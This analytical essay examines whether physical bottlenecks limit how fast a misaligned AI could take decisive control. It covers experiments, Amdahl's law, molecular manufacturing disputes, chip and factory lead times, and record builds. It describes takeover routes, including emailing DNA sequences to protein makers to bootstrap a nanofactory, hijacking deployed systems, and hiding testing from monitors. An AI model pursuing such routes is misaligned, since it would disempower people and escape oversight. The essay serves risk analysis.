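# Whether physical delays limit how fast a misaligned AI could take decisive control

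## What decisive control means and how delay could limit it

In a hypothetical AI takeover, an artificial intelligence system gains power over people against their will. Most discussion concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Such a system could copy itself in minutes and might reason far faster than any person. Factories, rockets and laboratory experiments do not speed up to match, so a system that needed them would have to wait. Researchers disagree about whether this wait sets a minimum time for a takeover, and whether people could notice and act before that time ran out.

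### Decisive strategic advantage

Discussions of decisive control usually start with the "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, place it fourth in a sequence of five steps: people build an AI that can improve itself, it does so repeatedly, the result is far more intelligent than any human, it gains the advantage, and it uses the advantage to cause a catastrophe. The last two steps are distinct because a system could hold the advantage and never use it to cause a catastrophe. For the sake of the model, and without endorsing the view, Barrett and Baum assume that humanity losing control of its own destiny is not in itself a catastrophe.

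Decisive control is a position so strong that no remaining person, state or rival AI can reverse it. "World domination" is a vague test for this. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023; first published in Japanese in 2018) offers a more precise one, which is that the leading agent must have effective countermeasures against all possible moves by its opponents.

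Whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition. *Decisive strategic advantage* (undated), an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that technology good enough to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) applies the same idea to rival AI developers. If capability rises in small steps, being one step ahead of a rival may not be enough to dominate it. An actor at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but have no decisive advantage over one at level 29.

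The size of the gap a leader needs depends on what the leader has to do with it. In a guest contribution to a reading guide by Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely. A commenter, diegocaleiro, replied that the team would not need to outproduce everyone, since defeating a well-chosen target, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. Christiano answered that war also takes heavy investment in people and equipment, and that a rich firm was more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start stealing other people's without serious repercussions. The exchange contains much of the argument about physical delay, because outproducing the world takes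 a great many factories, while disarming the right opponents may take very few or none.

Takeover also differs from "takeoff", which refers to how fast an AI's abilities grow. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff as one that lasts minutes, hours or days. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, also treat takeoff as a question of how fast capabilities grow. An AI could go through a fast takeoff and still own no robots, weapons or power stations. Grace notes that even a very capable AI might not act as a single strategic unit, because its many copies might answer to different owners.

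### Disruption, coercion, lasting control and extinction

Accounts of AI catastrophe often run together outcomes that need quite different physical means.

Disruption is easier to achieve than decisive control. An AI would need only access to the computers that run payment systems or a power grid to shut them down and do enormous damage, but people would keep the staff, tools and authority to repair it. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the two outcomes as separate premises. One is that AI systems seeking power in unintended ways will collectively cause, say, more than a trillion dollars of damage. Another is that this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity. A reader can accept the premise about damage and reject the one about disempowerment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that, in systems generally, losing control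 of a part need not mean losing control of the whole, though sometimes the loss spreads from the part to the whole, as it did on the *Titanic*.

Coercion needs a credible threat and someone with the authority to give in to it. In May 1940 the Dutch army capitulated after German bombers destroyed the centre of Rotterdam and Germany threatened Utrecht with the same. Almost all of the country's people were still alive and most of its buildings were still standing. The occupation ended after five years because Germany could not stop forces beyond its reach from coming back. Coercion can therefore succeed quickly and with limited destruction without being decisive. The forum entry on decisive strategic advantage suggests that domination may be a much higher bar than a threat of destruction, perhaps requiring safety from future attacks as well as existing ones.

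Decisive control must last, so its physical requirements are ongoing. The AI must keep every remaining opponent from rearming. It must also keep its own computers powered, cooled and repaired, using either machines it controls or people who keep working for it. The force needed at first may still be small. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions where the plotters could prevent other forces from intervening. But a coup takes over one state, usually with its civil service, power plants and food supply intact, and leaves other states outside its control.

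Extinction is the most demanding outcome. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, describes a study of whether AI could cause it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The study concluded that an AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and then keep operating without human support. Hundreds of thousands of scattered survivors would defeat an attempt at extinction, but they might not be able to take anything back from the AI. An AI already in lasting control would have no deadline for whatever it did next.

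Existing scales do not always have a place for this middle case, permanent rule over a living population. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) ranks scenarios by severity and by persistence, or how hard the harm is to interrupt. Its categories are "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is maximally severe and permanent, such as extinction. Permanent rule over a living population is as persistent as a strict loss but less severe. Persistence matters more than severity for judging how long a takeover takes, because a takeover is complete once nobody can undo it, however many people are still alive.

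### Delays, production rates and doubling times

Physical work can be slow because the first output takes a long time to arrive, because the rate of output is low, or because the means of production have to multiply first. Extra money helps much more with some of these delays than with others.

Suppose a factory has a lead time *L*, the time from ordering it to having it in working use, and then makes *r* units a month. The time to obtain *N* units is

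$$t = L + \frac{N}{r}$$

If a hypothetical plant takes nine months to build and then makes 1,000 drones a month, it will have made 12,000 drones 21 months after construction starts. Building a second plant at the same time would cut this to 15 months, but no number of extra plants could cut it below the nine months that construction takes.

The arithmetic changes when the product helps to make more of itself, as robots might if they built robot factories. If a stock of *N*₀ units has a doubling time *D*, then reaching *N* units takes

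$$t = L + D \log_2\!\left(\frac{N}{N_0}\right)$$

Going from a thousand robots to a million takes about ten doublings. With no initial delay, that would take five years if the number doubled every six months, or ten months if it doubled every month. Both doubling times are within the range that *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes as possible for industrial output once AI and robots replace human labour, which is a doubling every few years or even months. Such growth is often called an industrial explosion.

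Some of this time is a hard limit, meaning a minimum set by physics. The rest comes from queues, permits, working hours and cost, and a sufficiently rich or well-organised actor can shorten it. Takahashi states that every physical phenomenon has a time constant, a characteristic time that it needs, which experiments on it cannot ignore. Takahashi's subject is an AI trying to improve its own hardware, but the principle also applies to weapons and factories. In Luuk's model of scientific discovery, which separates the two kinds of delay, each test takes a fixed time however intelligent the experimenter is, and steps that require official authorisation take longer still.

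The time a project took in the past gives only an upper bound on the time physics requires, because some of it may have been ordinary delay. For example, a factory that took four years to open may have spent two of them waiting for permits and a grid connection. A hard limit also applies only to a particular method, and another method may reach the same goal sooner. Gravity fixes how long a spacecraft coasts along a given path between two orbits, but a craft with more fuel can take a faster path.

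### The fastest route and the response window

Barrett and Baum present their model as a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace how a failure could happen. Some branches require all of their conditions to hold, while others require only one. The tree records only whether each condition is true or false, but durations are easy to add. If one step must wait for another, their times add up, while steps that run in parallel take only as long as the slowest one. The critical path is the sequence of dependent steps that takes the longest, and its duration is the minimum time the whole plan can take.

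Between alternative plans, the quickest one counts. If *T*₁, *T*₂ and so on are the critical-path times of all the routes that would really end in decisive control, the fastest possible takeover takes

$$T_{\min} = \min(T_1, T_2, \ldots)$$

This puts a heavier burden of proof on anyone who argues that a takeover must be slow. They have to show that every route is slow, including routes nobody has thought of. A single fast route is enough to show that a takeover could be fast, though it must lead all the way to decisive control and not just to disruption. The formula also covers only what is possible, and an AI might prefer a slow plan that is likely to work over a fast one that probably would not.

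The danger of a route also depends on the response window, which is the time between the first usable warning of a takeover and the point after which nobody can reverse it. People have a chance to stop the takeover if this window is longer than the time they need to notice, agree and act. Takahashi describes a similar race between rival AIs, in which a temporary lead becomes permanent if the leader exploits it before the others catch up.

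Suppose, using invented numbers, that a misaligned AI has two routes to decisive control. Route A requires a new weapon, with three months of research, nine months to build a plant and six months of production. These steps cannot overlap, so the route takes 18 months. Route B takes over existing systems in two weeks and needs no new hardware. The fastest takeover therefore takes two weeks, even if delays stretch route A to three years. Closing route B would raise the minimum to 18 months.

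Even with route B closed, people might not have those 18 months to act. Suppose companies had already done the research, built the plant and completed five of the six months of production for ordinary commercial reasons, without alarming anyone. The AI would then need only one more month of production, while the authorities might need three months to respond.

| Case (all numbers invented) | Time still needed when the first warning comes | Does a three-month response arrive in time? |
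|---|---|---|
| Route A, starting from nothing, with a warning on the first day | 18 months | Yes |
| Route A, with 17 months of work already finished | 1 month | No |
| Route B, with a warning on the first day | 2 weeks | No |

Only the part of a physical delay that comes after the warning protects people. In both rows for route A, research, construction and production took 18 months in total, but in the second row, 17 of those months had passed before there was anything to notice.

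### Three answers

One view is that physical bottlenecks rule out a fast takeover. Luuk holds a qualified version of it. If "fast" means minutes to a couple of weeks, Luuk argues, no route that depends on new physical inventions can be fast, because testing them takes months to years. Luuk exempts purely digital routes and cases where machinery capable of catastrophe already exists behind a narrow authorisation barrier.

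On another view, physical bottlenecks delay a takeover by months or years but don't prevent it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest something similar about states that control their AI. They write that slow progress in robotics may, at least in the short term, keep AI from making weapons quickly enough for a decisive advantage.

Others think the bottlenecks hardly matter, because the systems an AI would need are already in place. Forethought describes how a small group of people with powerful AI could seize robots that a military had already deployed. In the discussion under Grace's guide, AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo applied the idea to AI itself. He suggested that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them and in charge when the fighting ended. He was defending a comparison with the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires,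 in which a few hundred men prevailed with the help of local allies. Another commenter had objected that the Spaniards also owed much to the diseases they brought.

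## How far thinking can replace experiments

Some routes to decisive control depend on a weapon, material or machine that does not yet exist. A misaligned AI might design one in an afternoon, but it would still need to find out whether the design worked. Testing software can take seconds, but a physical object has to be built before it can be tested, and the test itself can be slow. For example, it takes six months to test directly whether a seal will hold for that long.

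### One round of design and testing

Suppose an AI wants a turbine blade made of a new alloy, so that a military drone's engine can run hotter. The design stage is almost all thinking, so faster thinking shortens it. But some of that thinking is heavy computation, which can be slow. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, points out in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023) that high-quality quantum chemistry simulations can take days or weeks even on supercomputers.

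Next, people or robots have to obtain the metal, melt it, cast it and machine it. Better instructions prevent mistakes, but they don't make the metal cool faster or the supplier's lorry arrive sooner. Then the engine has to run hot in a test for, say, 300 hours, however quickly an AI can read the sensors.

If the blade cracks after 190 hours, the AI has to revise the design. This step is also thinking, and a good diagnosis can save an extra round. But the diagnosis may need more measurements, because a theory of alloys can't reveal every cause of failure. According to titotal, a large part of practical engineering is working out why the last experiment failed, and the cause may be as mundane as a colleague contaminating the samples.

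In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, US Navy engineering officer Sean Lavelle describes the same cycle at the scale of an arms programme. Battlefield observations lead to ideas, laboratories establish the science, engineers build prototypes, test ranges check them and factories produce them. Skilled human thinking is now the scarcest input at every step. Once AI makes such thinking abundant, Lavelle expects laboratories, test ranges and production lines to become the bottleneck. Some faults also appear only in use. Pilots of the P-51 Mustang, a Second World War fighter, reported poor range and altitude performance, and engineers responded by fitting the Merlin engine. Lavelle still thinks AI could shorten military innovation from decades to weeks, and urges the United States to expand its test facilities before that happens.

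### Amdahl's law

When thinking speeds up and testing does not, testing soon takes most of the time. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about programs that extra processors could speed up only in part. Let a project take time *T*, of which a fraction *p* is thinking, and let an AI think *s* times faster than the people it replaces. The thinking now takes *pT*/*s*, and everything else still takes (1 − *p*)*T*. Dividing the old total by the new one gives

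$$\text{speedup} = \frac{T}{(1-p)T + pT/s} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of a project's time, faster thinking alone cannot speed up the project by more than a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), no matter how fast an AI thinks. For example, if thinking makes up 80% of a five-year project, an AI that thinks ten times faster finishes in 1.4 years. An AI that thinks infinitely fast still needs one year, which is a fivefold speedup.

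Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept this arithmetic, although they are the best-known defenders of the view that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all thinking, could take over quickly. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip becomes only two and a half times faster.

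### Fewer, quicker and parallel tests

The year of testing in the five-year project is a minimum only while the tests stay the same. Suppose the testing consists of *R* rounds, each of which has to wait for the result of the round before, and each round takes a time *τ*. The project then takes

$$t = \frac{pT}{s} + R\,\tau$$

Amdahl's law describes what happens when *s* grows. An AI could also reduce *R* by choosing its experiments better, and *τ* by finding a quicker test.

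| Five-year project (all numbers invented) | Thinking | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the thinking | 4 years | 12 rounds of a month | 5 years |
| AI thinks 10 times faster | 5 months | 12 rounds of a month | 17 months |
| AI thinks 10,000 times faster | 3.5 hours | 12 rounds of a month | 12 months |
| The same AI needs fewer rounds | 3.5 hours | 4 rounds of a month | 4 months |
| It also finds a quicker test | 3.5 hours | 4 rounds of a week | 4 weeks |

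Raising the thinking speed from 10 to 10,000 times saves five months here. Choosing experiments well enough to skip eight rounds saves eight more months. The law therefore sets no permanent minimum. The remaining time is the number of results that must come in sequence, multiplied by the length of the shortest test anyone can trust.

Yudkowsky and Soares list several ways to shrink both numbers. Old observations may already contain the answer. Many quick, unreliable tests may together be as good as one slow test, and a single complicated experiment may settle several questions for anyone able to untangle the data. An engineer can also skip a test by building a device that works whichever of the ten most likely answers is correct. People already replace tests with thinking when tests are expensive. Software developers try things constantly because little is lost when something fails, while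 the designers of space probes think for a long time beforehand and fit general-purpose instruments that they can later use for unplanned experiments.

Running tests in parallel saves time when the tests do not depend on each other. A laboratory can age twelve candidate alloys in twelve furnaces in the same month, but adding furnaces does not shorten the month each alloy needs. A test that depends on an earlier result must also wait for that result, unless the laboratory prepares for every possible result in advance. The number of experiments this requires multiplies with each round. With ten options at each of three rounds, trying every combination at once takes 1,000 experiments.

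*If Anyone Builds It* uses the Human Genome Project as its main historical example of people speeding up the slow steps in their own work. The project's planners expected it to take 15 years and cost $3 billion. It finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using improved methods that made the work far faster, but the project had already run for about 11 years by then. A team that started with those methods might have needed only a couple of years, instead of the 13 needed by a team that had to invent them first.

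Automated laboratories, in which robots handle the samples and software picks the next experiment, mainly remove the waiting between steps. A laboratory with staff for 40 hours a week stands idle for the other 128, so robots working around the clock could do about four times as much handling. How much this shortens a round of experiments depends on how long the samples take to grow or react. If a round consists of two days of handling and five days of cell growth, eliminating the handling time cuts it from seven days to five. Human cells in culture typically need about a day to divide, so a thousandfold increase takes about ten days with or without a robot. If a reaction takes only a minute, handling accounts for nearly all of the delay, and automation can make rounds many times shorter.

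An AI would also need access to such a laboratory. titotal thinks a massively automated system might overcome the human-scale delays, but that building one would be a huge undertaking. That objection weakens as companies and universities build more automated laboratories for their own reasons.

### A simulation of choosing experiments

The effect of choosing experiments better is hard to measure, but Luuk tried to isolate it in a computer simulation. An agent faces 100 real hypotheses, some of which it cannot test until it has confirmed others. Every test takes the same fixed time. A successful test raises the agent's score and may make further hypotheses testable, while a failed one only uses up time. Luuk can also add "noise" hypotheses, which never succeed.

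The model represents intelligence as a single number, *β*, the probability that the agent picks the most productive hypothesis available. Otherwise it picks at random. Luuk's "regular" agent has a *β* of 0.1 and the "superintelligent" agent has 0.9. Two of the scenarios differ only in noise. In both, the agent starts with 70 of the 100 hypotheses confirmed, and each test takes one step. The table gives the average number of steps each agent took, over 100 runs, to make every gain it could find.

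| Noise | Regular agent | Superintelligent agent | Speed advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0 steps | 12.2 steps | 1.8 times |
| Three noise hypotheses for each real one | 97.8 steps | 13.1 steps | 7.5 times |

Adding noise made the superintelligent agent take slightly longer and the regular agent take more than four times as long, which quadrupled the superintelligent agent's advantage. Luuk calls this the "fast-takeoff dilemma". Greater intelligence saves little time on easy problems, where little is wasted, and gives a large advantage on hard ones, where the agent must still wait for the necessary tests. In a harder scenario, where the agents knew little at the start and each test took 100 time units, the superintelligent agent was 8.9 times faster than the regular one but still needed 979 units. Even an agent that always chose the best available test needed 902.

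The size of the advantage has a ceiling that follows from the definition of *β*. If a share *r* of the available hypotheses is productive, an agent picks a productive one with probability *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. With 0.9 for the superintelligent agent and 0.1 for the regular one, the ratio between them is

$$M = \frac{0.9 + 0.1\,r}{0.1 + 0.9\,r}$$

The superintelligent agent's advantage is about 1.7 when half of the hypotheses are productive, and approaches 0.9/0.1, or nine, as productive hypotheses become very rare. Luuk chose the 0.9 and the 0.1, so the nine does not measure how much better a real superintelligence would be than a scientist.

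Thinking takes no time in this model, so every agent is already at the Amdahl limit and the simulation measures only the number of wasted tests. Within its rules, it clearly shows that good choices eliminate wasted tests but not necessary ones. It can't show how many tests a real weapon would need or how long each would take, so 13 steps could take 13 minutes or 13 months.

The model's rules also exclude most of the shortcuts that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. The agent runs one test at a time, learns only whether it succeeded, and cannot invent a faster test. Luuk calls the fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment" and accepts that better instruments could make later tests much faster, once they had been developed and checked. Luuk also argues that more informative experiments would reduce the number of tests only by a constant factor. But a constant factor can matter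 a great deal to a takeover, since a tenfold reduction turns a year of testing into about five weeks.

### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

The boldest claim for thinking over testing concerns molecular manufacturing, a form of nanotechnology in which tiny machines would assemble products molecule by molecule. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky argued that an AI much smarter than people could learn from much less evidence than they need. One bit of information, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question, can eliminate at most half of the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. At that rate, thirty questions could single out one hypothesis among a billion. But each question would have to divide the remaining probability in half, and a test that shows one design failing may rule out only that design, unless a good theory connects its failure to the failure of many others.

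Yudkowsky's example of a takeover needs very little new equipment. The AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then pays or persuades someone to mix the proteins. The mixed proteins form a crude first "nanofactory", which builds stronger machinery. That machinery spreads around the world and kills everyone at once. He called this his "lower-bound model" because a real superintelligence might think of something better.

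Yudkowsky and Soares give the reasons in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from *If Anyone Builds It*. Living cells prove that microscopic factories are possible. Algae run on sunlight and can double in number in less than a day, and ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, follow coded instructions. Yudkowsky and Soares think a designer could do much better than nature, because evolution can reach only designs that are useful at every step, and because relatively weak forces hold its folded proteins together. They draw on *Nanosystems* (1992) for what might be possible. In that book, the engineer Eric Drexler calculated the performance of machines made from stiff, strongly bonded materials such as diamond. Proteins could help to build the first of these machines, as they already help to build bone and wood.

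Their stated best guess is that inventing the technology "seems mostly like a cognitive challenge" and that the testing phase need not be very long. Living cells show that such machines can exist, but they are weaker evidence that testing can be short, because evolution found them through an enormous number of trials and nobody has yet shown how many a good designer could skip.

The chemistry-based case against diamondoid nanobots comes from titotal, who looked into scientists' attempts to build them. In the early 2000s, a group called the Nanofactory Collaboration set out to build diamond structures by pressing atoms into place with a fine tip, and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of its members were theorists. One of the group's papers simulated a tip meant to pick up a pair of carbon atoms and leave it on a diamond surface. The simulated attempt failed every time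 with silicon in the tip and four times out of five with germanium. In a later, more advanced simulation, the germanium tip succeeded every time, which titotal found hard to believe. A commenter in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* suggested why the later result might be right. Both simulations relied on approximations, and only an experiment could have shown which was correct.

That experiment never happened. The one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. The microscope's tip kept losing its atomic structure. On silicon the team could repair a tip by pushing it into the sample, but on diamond it had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon, where it had more success. The theorists' calculations about the best tip were of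 no practical use until someone could see the diamond surface.

Yudkowsky guessed in 1999 that this kind of nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, while titotal guessed that it was at least 60 years away at the 2023 rate of research, if it was possible at all. The post *Grey goo is unlikely* also objects that controlling individual atoms during a reaction takes a large and intricate arrangement of other atoms around them, very like an enzyme. If so, machines that place atoms freely may have to look much more like living cells than Drexler's designs do.

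Several readers replied that we can infer little about a superintelligence from past human difficulties. One wrote that a persuasive argument would have to be physical, for instance that the necessary bonds need more energy than a tiny machine could store. Another pointed out that weeks or even months of simulation would not matter to a patient AI that nobody had noticed. These replies have some force, because the Nottingham project was one small team working for ten months, and its failure is weak evidence of what thousands of tireless researchers could do. It is better evidence of the kind of obstacle they would meet. The difficulty of restoring a tip on diamond emerged in the lab, after years of theoretical work that had not accounted for it.

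Readers also disagreed about how much the nanotechnology example matters. One compared its defenders to a passenger who insists that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then predicts that it will hit a sandbar when an engineer finds the boilers sound. The ship may still sink, but the passenger deserves a little less trust. Another reader answered that the real prediction was of a saboteur aboard, and that the boilers were only an example. Yudkowsky and Soares take the second position. They write that their guess about nanotechnology is not critical to their book's argument, and the book's takeover story doesn't involve atomically precise manufacturing. Some of titotal's readers thought ordinary biotechnology was a likelier danger than diamond machines. A successful case against Drexler's machines would therefore rule out one very fast route to takeover, but not the others.

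### Amodei's limiting factors

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), takes a position between these two. Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He then asks what would hold it back, and names five factors:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and hardware have their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
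- **Missing data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** Even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- **People.** Laws, habits and clinical trials slow down things that already work.
- **The laws of physics.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei expects all of these limits except the laws of physics to loosen over time. An AI might find a way to learn from cell cultures what researchers now need live animals to learn, or help build a bigger particle accelerator faster. He estimates that in biology, AI could make major discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that it could fit 100 years into one, because experiments and work on hardware involve unavoidable delays and require some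 "irreducible" number of rounds.

Part of Amodei's evidence is that thinking, rather than testing, has often been the bottleneck. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Where testing was the bottleneck, it could sometimes go much faster than usual. Regulators approved mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough.

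A commenter on *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion of the essay on the forum LessWrong, asked how anyone could be confident that there was no way at all to speed up or avoid most of these bottlenecks. That is a fair challenge to any claim that the limits are permanent. It gives less reason to think an AI could get around them quickly, because a new method usually needs testing too.

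Amodei's tenfold figure also doesn't show that a five-year weapons project would take six months, because ten times as many discoveries a year could come from ten times as many projects running side by side, each as slow as before. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* similarly argues that measures of economic growth may be of little help in predicting when a particular technology, such as a bioweapon or molecular nanotechnology, would arrive. A takeover might need only one invention, which could come much earlier or later than average progress suggests.

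One of the five factors would also work differently for a misaligned AI. Amodei writes that an AI with good values would not want to break laws or harm people. A misaligned AI could skip the safety trials that slow medicine down, since it would need to know only that its weapon worked. If it had to work in secret, though, it would lose much of the parallel testing that speeds up research. The post *Making Nanobots isn’t a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* adds that most of what an AI would need to learn about nanomachines is specific to nanomachines, so it could not learn this from experiments on unrelated subjects. Anyone monitoring the laboratories where the AI ran its tests might therefore notice them before they were finished.

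## How long factories, machines and chips take to make

After a design passes its tests, making it in useful numbers usually means waiting for machines, buildings and electricity. The machines that print the most advanced computer chips arrive more than a year after a customer orders them, and a new factory to put them in takes four or five years. But part of a typical lead time goes to waiting behind other customers' orders. A misaligned AI with enough money, or with control over the supplier, could jump that queue. It would find it harder to shorten the polishing, etching and testing that follow.

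### From order to working machine

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers, the thin discs of silicon that factories later cut into chips. Nearly every leading-edge chip depends on them, and only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. The lead time *L* for one machine is roughly

$$L = \frac{B}{r} + t_{\text{parts}} + t_{\text{assembly}} + t_{\text{transport}} + t_{\text{installation}} + t_{\text{ramp}}$$

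Here *B* is the number of machines that earlier customers have ordered, *r* is the number the supplier completes each month, and the ramp is the increase from first output to full output. The actual time is often shorter than this sum because a supplier can make parts while the customer is still in the queue.

ASML ended 2025 with €38.8 billion of unfilled orders, about 14 months of sales at that year's rate. By July 2026, ASML had sold nearly all the EUV machines it could make in 2027, according to The Next Web's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The length of this wait isn't set by physics, and a rich buyer can shorten its own wait by paying another customer to give up its place. This creates no extra machines, and the other customer waits longer.

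The parts for chipmaking machines are hard to make faster. The German company Zeiss, for instance, has to polish the mirrors to within a fraction of a nanometre. More polishing equipment would produce more mirrors a month, but each mirror would still take just as long to polish.

Assembling and testing an ASML machine took about 22 weeks until recently, and the company is cutting that to 15 or 16. According to The Next Web, it is dropping some tests, moving research projects out of its clean rooms to make space for production, and removing bottlenecks at its suppliers. Nearly a third of the 22 weeks was therefore not technically necessary. The shorter build also raises output and shrinks the queue, because a clean-room bay that finishes a machine every 15.5 weeks produces 3.4 a year instead of 2.4.

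The machine then travels by air in pieces, and engineers reassemble it in the customer's factory. The research group Epoch AI estimates that delivery takes 12 to 18 months from the order and that a major factory upgrade takes about two years in total, which leaves 6 to 12 months to install the machine and ramp up production.

| Step for an EUV machine | Approximate time | What mainly sets it | What round-the-clock automated work could remove |
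|---|---|---|---|
| Queue and parts | 7 to 14 months | Supplier's capacity | Most of the queue, once output rises; little of the time each part needs |
| Assembly and testing | 15 to 22 weeks | Organisation, then the length of the tests | Idle shifts and handovers |
| Transport | Days to weeks | Packing and flights | Very little |
| Installation and ramp | 6 to 12 months | Repeated trial runs | Idle shifts, but not the time each trial takes |

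### A wafer's passage through the factory

A leading-edge wafer spends about three months in the factory, going through more than a thousand steps that deposit, pattern, etch and clean its layers. It then needs further work to become a usable AI chip. In its model of the AI chip supply chain, Epoch AI assumes that factories make the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships. It also assumes that another plant packages the dies with stacks of fast memory about eight weeks before shipment.

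Chip factories already run day and night, and automated carriers already move the wafers, so longer hours would save almost nothing. Waiting is a better target. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and random processing times, a wafer's average wait at a machine is

$$W = s\,\frac{u}{1-u}$$

where *s* is the average processing time and *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. At a machine that is busy 75% of the time, the average wait is three times the processing time. At 90% it is nine times. Real factories schedule their work and do better than this, but the trade-off remains, and owners of very expensive machines want them busy.

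A factory can therefore get wafers out sooner by making fewer of them. Managers already do this on a small scale with "hot lots", urgent batches that go to the front of every queue while other batches wait. An AI that urgently needed a few thousand special chips could use the same method, but it wouldn't help an AI that needed millions, since that would take the factory's whole output.

### Buildings and power equipment

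Much of the time it takes to open a factory or a data centre has little to do with construction. Epoch AI estimates the following lead times for AI companies and their suppliers:

| What the buyer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of AI chips | About 6 months |
| A data centre costing a few billion dollars | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or its power plant | 2 to 3 years |
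| A major upgrade of an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

American chip factories took about two and a half years to build, on average, between 2010 and 2020. Epoch AI notes that federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, although it expects them to delay fewer projects now. An AI with a cooperative government could skip the review and still need most of the two and a half years to build a factory.

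Even in construction, delays that seem physically fixed may depend on the method. Engineers usually rate concrete by its strength after 28 days, a figure tied to one recipe and the standard test for it, but builders put weight on the concrete long before that. Rapid-setting cement, which crews use to repair airport runways overnight, can carry traffic within hours, though it costs more and gives workers less time to pour it.

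Lead times can change a lot even when the product stays the same. American buyers of large transformers, which connect power stations and data centres to the grid, waited about a year in 2021 and about two and a half years in 2025. Manufacturers still wound the coils, dried the insulation and tested the transformers in much the same way, so nearly all the extra time was spent waiting in a queue. Three companies make most of the world's large gas turbines, and in 2025 some buyers faced waits of up to seven years. Epoch AI's figure of two to three years for a large power plant therefore looks optimistic for anyone joining that queue. A buyer can avoid the queue by using smaller engines, rented turbines or an existing power station.

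For interceptor missiles, which shoot down other missiles, the production rate matters as much as the wait for the first delivery. An order typically takes two years or more to arrive. Lockheed Martin delivered about 620 of its PAC-3 MSE interceptors, used by the Patriot air-defence system, in 2025. At that rate, 2,000 would take more than three years. In January 2026 the company and the US government agreed to raise capacity to 2,000 a year over seven years. The companies that supply the seekers and rocket motors have to expand too. These delays would also slow people trying to rebuild their defences during a takeover.

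### Record builds

Some builders have finished in a fraction of the usual time.

| Build | Record | A more usual time |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's Shanghai car factory, 2019 | 168 working days | About two years for Tesla's factory near Berlin |
| xAI's first Colossus data centre, 2024 | 122 days | 1 to 2 years |
| The cargo ship *Robert E. Peary*, 1942 | Under 5 days from laying the keel to launch | About six weeks for similar ships later in the war |

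Tesla already made the same car in California, so it had a tested design and a working production line to copy. Chinese state banks lent it money, the local authorities issued permits quickly, and experienced construction companies were available. Tesla imported most of the parts at first. The 168 days measure how fast a rich company could build a factory when the design, parts and builders already existed, in a country with the world's largest car industry.

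xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, moved its computers into an empty appliance factory in Memphis and brought in mobile gas turbines while it waited for more power from the grid. It also bought over 100,000 AI chips that were in production already. If those chips took the usual 16 weeks or so to get from logic die to shipment, Nvidia's suppliers must have made nearly all of the dies by the second week of the 122 days. According to Epoch AI, Colossus then doubled in computing capacity between September 2024 and February 2025.

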